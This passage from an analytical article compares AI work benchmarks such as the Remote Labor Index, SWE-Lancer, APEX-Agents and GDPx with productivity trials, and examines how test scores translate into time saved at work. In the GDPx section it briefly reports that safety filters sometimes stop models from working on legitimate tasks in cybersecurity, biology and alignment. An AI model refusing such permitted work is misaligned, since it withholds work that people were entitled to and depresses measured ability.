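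Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, compared with more than an hour for GDPval's graders. They also knew which deliverable was the professional's, so someone who distrusted AI could have rejected borderline work. But this can't have mattered much in the first round, when most failures were obvious.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but two people who each rejected 97 percent of deliverables at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

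### First results and common failures

Manus, a commercial AI agent, had the highest automation rate in October 2025, completing six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five, GPT-5 four, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. These numbers are too small for the ranking to mean much. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent.

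Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons into four kinds of fault, and a deliverable could have more than one:

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these faults would be obvious to any client. Agents submitted videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, drawings made of basic geometric shapes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The agents' few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, collecting data from websites and programming interactive charts.

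The set-up probably made the first results worse. According to Brand and Burnham, agents originally had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The agents ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable alternatives. Some agents also relied on a separate video-generation model that often got written text wrong.

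### SWE-Lancer and real prices for software work

OpenAI published SWE-Lancer in February 2025, seven months before GDPval. SWE-Lancer also uses real jobs from Upwork, but only in software. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer* reports more than 1,400 tasks worth a total of $1 million, from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. A model is credited with the original price of each job it completes, so one that can fix only the cheapest bugs may complete many tasks and still earn little.

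For engineering tasks, an automated test runs the finished software from end to end and checks that it works. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. For management tasks, the model chooses between several technical proposals and passes if it picks the one that the original manager picked. This rewards agreement with that manager even if another proposal was just as good.

When SWE-Lancer launched, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about a quarter of the engineering tasks in its Diamond subset. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)* lists 74.6 percent for GPT-5.2 and 81.4 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers report these scores themselves, and their set-ups changed over the year, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But small differences in set-up can't explain a tripling in less than a year.

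### TheAgentCompany and its simulated colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 175 tasks at a fictional small software firm, including programming, project management and financial analysis. Each agent has a computer and can find code, documents and schedules on the firm's internal websites. It can also message colleagues, who are played by another AI model.

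An agent can ask these colleagues questions, which GDPval doesn't allow. In one finance task, an agent can't pass every part unless it contacts the right finance director to resolve ambiguous questions. The tasks themselves are less realistic, because Xu et al. drew on O*NET, their own experience and brainstorming with language models, not on work that a firm had paid for.

Each task has several checkpoints, such as downloading the right code or collecting accurate data. Programs check most of them, and an AI model judges the rest. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. There is also a partial score for each task:

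0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

The best agent in the revised paper used Gemini 2.5 Pro. It completed 30.3 percent of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3 percent. It must therefore have earned about 48 percent of the available points (2 × 39.3 − 30.3), including many on tasks it didn't finish.

When the test came out in December 2024, the best agent completed 24 percent of the tasks. The rise to 30.3 percent is only 11 more tasks, a small enough difference that it could be due to chance.

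### Mercor's APEX and APEX-Agents

Mercor recruits professionals to create training data and tests for AI developers. Its first AI Productivity Index (APEX, now called APEX-1) gives models text-only tasks from investment banking, law, consulting and medicine. A model gets credit for each rubric criterion it meets. GPT-5 led with about 64 percent in autumn 2025, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 first with 75.6 percent in September 2026. Mercor expanded the test between those dates, so part of the difference may come from the new tasks.

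*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to ordinary office work. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects, each lasting five to ten days. They played roles such as partner and analyst, emailed each other and produced real deliverables. Each project generated an average of 166 files. For each of the 480 tasks, an agent has to find what it needs among these files, many of which are irrelevant.

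The final answer is often short. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from a separate set of accounts. The answer is one number, but the agent gets it wrong if it opens the wrong spreadsheet. Only 58 of the tasks require the agent to create or edit a file.

Experts estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours on average. Other experts then did 96 of them from scratch in an average of 1.37 hours, about a fifth less than the 1.70 hours estimated for those tasks. So Mercor's experts overestimated how long the work takes, as OpenAI's seem to have done, though by less.

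Each task has between one and ten criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human experts on 98.5 percent of 747 verdicts. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which had to choose the better of two deliverables, agreed with experts far less often.

Gemini 3 Flash also had the best score in the first results, so it might have favored its own work when grading. Vidgen and colleagues found only one case in 84 where it wrongly gave its own work credit, about the same rate as for other models.

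| Model | Passes a task on one attempt | Passes at least once in eight attempts | Passes all eight attempts | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |

The APEX-Agents results for repeated attempts measure how dependable each model is, which GDPval's headline score can't do. GPT-5.2 passed 40 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time. It passed the other 29 percent on some attempts and failed them on others, so an employer couldn't know in advance whether it would succeed.

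By late September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Mercor's leaderboard with 75.5 percent. That score isn't directly comparable with the original 24.0 percent, because Mercor had moved to version 1.1 of the dataset and changed the scaffold. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard also uses maximum reasoning effort and newer tools. Brand and Burnham suspected that the original scaffold hurt models' performance by making them choose among 79 tools, many of them thin wrappers around programs the models could already use.

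All 480 original tasks are public, along with their rubrics and correct answers, so contamination could also have contributed. But the best score was only 30 percent in February, and an increase of 45 points in seven months is hard to explain without much better models.

### GDPx and the case against shares of GDP

GDPx, a test that Kan and colleagues launched in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and materials science. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6.

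Kan and colleagues object to choosing fields by share of GDP because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few highly profitable uses. A slightly better model may be worth a lot of money to a chip designer but almost nothing to a concierge.

They also consider GDPval out of date because it appeared before AI agents were in wide use, and they call it "woefully inadequate" for evaluating the best models of late 2026. The criticism is fair for the human-graded score, which had little room left to rise by April.

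Their argument about revenue, though, is a forecast of where AI companies will make money. It doesn't address whether AI is getting better at the work most people do. GDPx could show rapid progress in chip design while models made no progress in ordinary administration.

GDPx also provides no evidence yet about 2025, because it has only one round of results and the leading models all date from 2026. Some of its scores understate ability because safety filters sometimes stop models such as Opus 5.5 and Astra from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

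### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Source of the tasks | What counts as success | First leader | Latest leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | A client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| SWE-Lancer, Diamond engineering tasks | Freelance software jobs | The software passes every test | About 26% (February 2025) | 81.4% (early 2026) |
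| TheAgentCompany | Researchers' tasks at an invented firm | Every checkpoint passed | 24% (December 2024) | 30.3% (2025) |
| APEX-1 | Professionals' text tasks | Credit for each criterion met | About 64% (autumn 2025) | 75.6% (September 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Professionals' tasks from acted-out projects | Every criterion met | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| GDPx | Hard tasks from specialist data companies | Score across 11 fields | 12.0% (November 2026) | 12.0% (November 2026) |

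Length does not seem to be the main reason agents fail at Remote Labor Index projects, although the average project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task. When the Center for AI Safety compared success rates with human completion times in July 2026, the rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. The tasks in APEX-Agents take a person less than two hours on average, yet the first model to lead its leaderboard passed fewer than a quarter of them.

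Task length seems to matter within a single kind of work, but it doesn't explain why a 3D animation is harder for a model than a spreadsheet. METR found that models succeeded less often on longer programming tasks, and models also won less often on GDPval's longer tasks.

**Acceptance and preference.** The Remote Labor Index is more lenient than GDPval in one respect, though its test of whether a client would accept the work sounds stricter. A deliverable that satisfies the brief as well as the professional's can pass this test even if it is slightly less polished, whereas a GDPval grader who notices the difference should record a loss.

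GDPval's data also suggest that strictness is not the explanation. Experts' ratings of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to human work imply that about four fifths of all its GDPval deliverables were usable. Scoring deliverables by whether they were acceptable would therefore have raised GPT-5's GDPval score, not lowered it to near 1.7 percent.

All-or-nothing marking matters more for APEX-Agents and TheAgentCompany, neither of which compares the AI's work with a person's. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5 percent of APEX-Agents criteria but passed only 24.0 percent of tasks. Partial credit would have raised its score by about 15 points, though it still failed to meet most of the criteria. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a model developer's report, similarly contrasts GDPval's emphasis on the quality of a finished product with APEX-Agents' emphasis on persistence under strict criteria.

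The difference in file types is the most convincing explanation for the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Agents in 2025 could write a report or program a chart, and such projects made up a good part of their successes. They usually failed when they had to make something and then check it by looking, listening or playing. An architect can see at once that a 3D model doesn't match the floor plan, but the agents often couldn't check for such errors or fix them. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as activities common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration.

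**Selection of hard tasks.** The professionals who wrote tasks for APEX-Agents could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then make them harder. Kan and colleagues also wanted hard tasks, ones that the best models solve less than a fifth of the time. A low first score on such a test is partly a result of this design and doesn't measure how much ordinary work models can do.

In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents and 12.0 percent on GDPx. APEX-Agents consists entirely of banking, consulting and legal tasks, yet nearly every model scores zero on GDPx's finance and legal tasks. A model can therefore seem almost ready for a profession or hopeless at it, depending on which of the profession's tasks the test includes.

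### The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached an automation rate of 15.8 percent, more than six times the first leader's. Converting the percentages that Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists into projects gives these totals out of 240:

| Company | Models up to September 2025 | November and December 2025 | 2026 |
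|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 | Gemini 3 Pro: 3 | None listed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 4 | GPT-5.2: 5 or 6 | GPT-5.5: 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 5 | Claude Opus 4.5: 9 | Opus 4.6: 10; Opus 4.8: 20; Fable 5: 38 |

GPT-5.2 has two entries because Scale Labs ran it at two reasoning-effort settings.

The Center for AI Safety's earlier announcement, *AISN #76*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. According to a Chinese trade report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent and still led comfortably.

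The test setup also changed. The three newest models had up to 24 hours for each project, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, criticised them and sent them back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The limit in the original test was $30.

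The Center for AI Safety reports no result for an older model in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the sixfold rise comes from better models. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of model progress, because both used the same scaffold. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the larger budget may have helped.

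The results also don't establish the Center for AI Safety newsletter's conclusion that progress sped up. The top score rose slowly to 4.2 percent with Opus 4.6 and then jumped, but the jump coincided with the new set-up.

Human evaluation remained essential because AI judges could exaggerate real progress. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, when human evaluators had given it 6.3 percent. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated how much the newest ones had improved.

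For example, when GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the model to discover this, and AI judges are still bad at using 3D software.

Fable 5 still failed more than 80% of the projects. It produced a much better engagement ring than earlier models had, but the ring's prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, did not meet professional standards.

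### Do the tests agree that models improved in 2025?

Scores rose on all three tests. The largest gain was on SWE-Lancer, where a 2024 model completed about a quarter of the engineering tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 74.6 percent in December 2025. The gain on TheAgentCompany was small. On the Remote Labor Index, the later 2025 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each completed more projects than their predecessors.

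The Remote Labor Index is weak evidence of progress in 2025 in particular. The three companies' earlier models completed 11 projects in total and their later ones completed 17 or 18, an increase that could be due to chance. The set-up also improved before Opus 4.5 was tested. Scale Labs lists no models from 2024, so the Index can't show how much better the 2025 models were than those.

To detect smaller improvements, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare the agents' work directly and computed Elo ratings, with the professionals' rating set at 1000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. They conclude that newer models generally rank higher than older ones. This is only loosely true in the first round, since GPT-5 had a lower rating than Grok 4, which came out a month earlier.

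GPT-5 scored 18.3 percent on APEX-Agents and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0. This seems to be clearer evidence of progress, but some of the gain may come from how Mercor built the test. Task writers could use three models, including GPT-5 but not GPT-5.2, to make tasks harder. All three scored between 18.3 and 18.4 percent, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored below Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. If writers kept the tasks that these three models failed, the models' scores would be too low compared with the others.

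GDPval shows faster progress than the Remote Labor Index. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the GDPval score that OpenAI publicised nearly doubled, and even the stricter "no ties" score implies a gain of about 0.6 units in the bell-curve model of quality. An equal gain on the Remote Labor Index would have raised OpenAI's total from four projects to about 15, but GPT-5.2 completed only five or six.

Some of that difference may be due to chance or to effort settings, since GPT-5.2 ran at default and medium effort on the Remote Labor Index and at a high setting on GDPval. But the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models improved much more in late 2025 at spreadsheets, slides and written work than at multimedia. The GDPval jump in December was real progress on a common kind of work, but it is not evidence that models improved as much at all computer work.

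These results don't support a plateau, either. The gains on SWE-Lancer are evidence that models had improved at more than exams, because a program grades the work by running the finished software, and skill at answering science questions doesn't affect the result. By mid-2026, models had also improved on the multimedia projects that the models of 2025 had almost always failed.

### What the makers of these tests sell

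Several of the organisations behind these tests have commercial interests in AI. Scale AI and Mercor sell data and evaluations to AI developers, and GDPx's 14 partners are specialised data companies. OpenAI, which made both SWE-Lancer and GDPval, sells AI models.

A data company benefits when a test shows that models fail at valuable work, because developers then have a reason to buy training data for that work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) reports that the 29 benchmarks in its index cover only 924 of 18,797 occupational tasks. The count may well be right, but it also promotes more tests of the kind Mercor makes.

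This incentive is a reason to be cautious about low scores on new tests, since the makers choose the tasks. It can't as easily produce a rising trend when old and new models are scored on the same test under the same conditions. A company could still produce one by selling developers training data very similar to its own test, which would raise scores without an equal improvement at other work.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. They found that models had mostly improved continuously and across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden leaps confined to narrow sets of tasks. The study covers only text, so it doesn't show how fast models improved at animation or 3D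 design. But it supports the direction of GDPval's trend, using far more tasks and without a data company choosing them.

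## From test scores to time saved and use at work

When OpenAI launched GDPval, it reported that the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the professionals. It added that these figures count only the time a model takes to produce a deliverable and the price of running it, and leave out the time people spend checking the work, asking for changes and fitting the result into their jobs.

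Patwardhan and colleagues also made estimates that include checking the work and redoing it when necessary. Most of the speed-up then disappears:

| Model | Wins or ties | Speed-up without checking | With checking, one attempt | With checking, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
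| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A speed-up of 2 means a task takes half as long with the model as without it, and a speed-up below 1 means it takes longer.

The speed-up calculated without the time spent checking the model's work is a poor measure of progress, because it fell as the models got better. GPT-4o finished a task in a little over a minute and GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, but graders liked GPT-5's work three times as often.

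### One attempt, with a person as backup

In the one-attempt estimate, a professional gives the task to a model and checks the deliverable. If it isn't good enough, the professional does the whole task without the model. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to check its work, and H is the time the professional needs to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues use the model's wins-or-ties rate as w, the probability that the deliverable is good enough.

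A professional takes 404 minutes on average. For checking, the researchers use 109 minutes, the average time graders spent on their first comparison for a task. GPT-5's expected time is therefore

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

The professional finishes the task in 360 minutes instead of 404, saving 44 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. The same calculation in dollars reduces the cost from $361 to $307, almost all of which is for the professional's time.

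A model saves time only if the work it spares the professional takes longer than running the model and checking its work. That requires wH to be greater than M + R, so the break-even win rate is

w = (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 = 28 percent

GPT-4o was far below this rate, and o4-mini was above it by less than the sampling error. By this estimate, using GPT-4o would have added an hour to a professional's work on each task, while using GPT-5 would have saved three quarters of an hour. A model can therefore improve for some time without being useful in an office, then become useful after a fairly small further gain. OpenAI's models probably became useful for GDPval's tasks between May 2024 and the summer of 2025.

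Checking time also limits the savings in this formula. Even if every deliverable were good enough, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each one, and the speed-up would be only 3.6 times. If GPT-5.5 were as fast as GPT-5 and its work took as long to check, its win rate of 84.9 percent would give a speed-up of 2.3 times. For models this good, faster checking would save more time than further improvements in the win rate.

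### Repeated attempts

A professional could also reject a bad deliverable and ask the model to try again. With unlimited attempts, the expected time is (M + R) / w. GPT-5 would need 2.6 attempts on average, taking 291 minutes. GPT-4o would need eight, and the professional would spend more than 14 hours checking them. The break-even win rate is still 28 percent, so allowing repeated attempts increases the time saved with a model above that rate and the time lost with one below it.

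Patwardhan and colleagues think this estimate understates the speed-up, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and get faster at checking. But they also apply the average win rate to every task, which overstates it. Suppose GPT-5's chance of success were 68 percent on half of the tasks and 10 percent on the other half. Its average would still be 39 percent, but the difficult tasks would need ten attempts each, and the speed-up would fall from 1.39 to 0.62. A sensible professional would give up on those tasks much earlier, so the example mainly shows the value of knowing in advance which tasks a model can do.

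### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

GPT-5's saving of 44 minutes is small enough that a modest change in the assumptions can eliminate it or multiply it.

| Assumption | GPT-5's speed-up, one attempt |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.12 |
| Professionals need half as long for the task | 0.85 |
| Writing the request takes an extra 44 minutes | 1.00 |
| Somebody also spends 109 minutes checking the professional's work | 1.20 |
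| Checking takes half as long | 1.32 |
| 80 percent of deliverables are good enough | 2.1 |

The most worrying assumption is how long professionals take to do the tasks, because the experts estimated this themselves. If their average estimate is twice the true time, as the recordings by Zeinali and colleagues suggest it may be, the break-even win rate doubles to 56 percent and using GPT-5 takes longer than doing the work without it.

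The formula also has no term for writing the request, which somebody in an office would have to do first.

The formula also does not account for models winning most often on short tasks, where there is less time to save. It multiplies the average win rate by the average task length, as if the two were unrelated. GPT-5 saves time only if the tasks it wins would take a professional more than 291 minutes on average. Half of the gold tasks take five hours or less, so GPT-5 may not have saved time.

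Other assumptions make the models look worse than they are. A grader reads unfamiliar files and compares two deliverables, whereas an employee checking a model's work already knows the files and reads only one deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time a supervisor would spend checking the professional's own work.

Most importantly, a deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be usable. If about four fifths of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, as the severity ratings imply, an employer satisfied with acceptable work would save about half of the professional's time. The formula also assumes that a professional who rejects a deliverable redoes the whole task, but adding a missing section to a report is usually much quicker than writing the report.

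### Errors that checking misses

The estimate only includes time spent before the professional accepts the deliverable. If the professional has missed an error, somebody may have to spend time on it later, but the formula would still count the task as a success.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues on programming with Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. The agent shortened individual tasks at first, but it also lowered code quality, which slowed later work. A test that compares single deliverables can't detect that slowdown.

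Rare catastrophic mistakes, which the published savings leave out, could cost even more. GPT-5 saves $54 per task, but about one in 55 of its deliverables would be catastrophic if used. If checking catches nine out of ten of these, one gets through in every 550 tasks. Savings on 550 tasks total about $30,000, so a single missed mistake that costs more would wipe them out. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost that much, but an error in a concierge's procedure manual probably couldn't.

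A fair comparison would also subtract the cost of the professionals' own catastrophic mistakes, whose frequency is unknown.

### GDPval gains and business use

OpenAI has since checked whether GDPval gains are associated with changes in what its customers do. Its study, *The demand for frontier intelligence* by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, came out on 2 December 2026. It covers the use of "frontier" models, OpenAI's most capable reasoning models at the time, by businesses that subscribe to ChatGPT.

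Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly frontier-model requests per active user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. The frontier models' share of requests therefore rose about 2.5-fold.

Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 kinds of business department. The frontier models' share of use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

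A correlation of 0.34 across only 19 departments is weak evidence. Differences in GDPval gains account for about 12 percent of the variation in growth (0.34 squared). A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero. If GDPval gains and use were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15 percent of the time.

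The true correlation could be stronger than 0.34. GDPval has few tasks per occupation, so the gain for any one department is uncertain, and such random error usually weakens the measured correlation.

But the correlation could have causes other than users noticing better work. A department where earlier models did badly had more room to gain on GDPval. It may also have used frontier models very little, so a small increase would be fast proportional growth. OpenAI might also have worked harder to improve its models for kinds of work where demand was already rising.

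The sample consists of OpenAI's business customers, who were already paying for ChatGPT, so it can't show whether better scores lead other companies to start using AI. The number of requests also doesn't measure their value. Mokski and Sarkar are suitably modest in concluding that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but don't account for everything that influences it.

Other OpenAI data show people giving AI longer assignments. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming and other work on a computer. In the first half of 2026, its number of active users grew more than fivefold, and fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. People are unlikely to keep delegating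 work on this scale if they always have to redo it, but the data don't show how often Codex completed such tasks well.

### METR's developer trials

A randomised trial can show how long the same work would have taken without AI, which usage data can't. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both released before OpenAI's o3.

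The 19 percent slowdown doesn't contradict GDPval. OpenAI's formula implies that using GPT-4o makes a GDPval task take 15 percent longer, because checking the output takes more time than the accepted work saves. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the tasks are very different. But a model can produce some good work and still slow down an expert who knows the project well.

METR's result is now mainly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks.

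| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial rules out zero effect, but the change from +19 to −18 percent between the trials is unlikely to be due to chance alone. By a rough calculation from the intervals, it is a little over twice its standard error. Better models may not be the only cause, because the developers had also gained experience with AI and had begun to use agents such as Claude Code.

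METR (2026) considers its later estimates unreliable, chiefly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to do tasks without AI.

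These problems are some evidence that the tools had become more useful, since developers turned down paid work to avoid giving them up. But their enthusiasm doesn't measure how much time the tools saved. In the first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by about 40 percentage points.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. By their median estimates, they worked three times as fast with AI, but their work became only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The difference may arise because AI leads people to do extra tasks that are quick but unimportant. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

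Respondents estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. This is weak evidence that newer tools were more useful, because respondents were recalling how productive they had been a year earlier. About 2 percent of those METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### Experiments that compare models

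Researchers can measure progress between models by giving similar people different models and comparing how long their work takes. A trial that compares work with and without AI doesn't measure this progress directly.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, each using one of 13 models. According to Merali's summary of the experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali randomly assigned participants to models trained with different amounts of computation. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people needed for tasks by about 8 percent, though the gains were smaller for agentic work.

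This is the best evidence here that model improvements up to 2025 were useful outside software, and it also helps interpret GDPval's scores. By OpenAI's formula, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cuts the expected time for a task from 464 to 360 minutes, a reduction of 22 percent over 15 months, or about 19 percent a year. Merali measured less than half that rate. The tasks were different, so the two rates needn't match, but even by OpenAI's formula, tripling the score saves a fairly modest amount of time.

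METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applied a similar design to newer models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot had only one task, on which faster code directly improves the result, so it provides little evidence about legal memos or nursing care plans. It avoids the main problem with METR's second developer trial, because nobody has to work without AI.

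### Savings across a whole job

Even large time savings on well-chosen tasks can amount to a small share of a working week. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimated workers' time savings on 156 kinds of task, which averaged 1.9 percent. The largest saving was 11.8 percent, for problem-solving and data analysis, followed by 9.8 percent for developing educational materials.

Ten kinds of task took longer with AI, mainly those involving physical coordination or handling customer complaints. GDPval leaves out such work, so its scores come from the part of a job where AI helps most. Less experienced workers also saved more time, by about 1.9 percentage points for a 20-year difference in experience. GDPval's task writers are very experienced, so a beginner may save more time than they would, but may also miss more of the model's errors.

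Newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the organisation, and none met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The tasks come from one small organisation's research work, and a model that misses the standard can still save staff time. But staff would still have to check the deliverables and fix some of them, and the same kind of work reduced GPT-5's speed-up from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.
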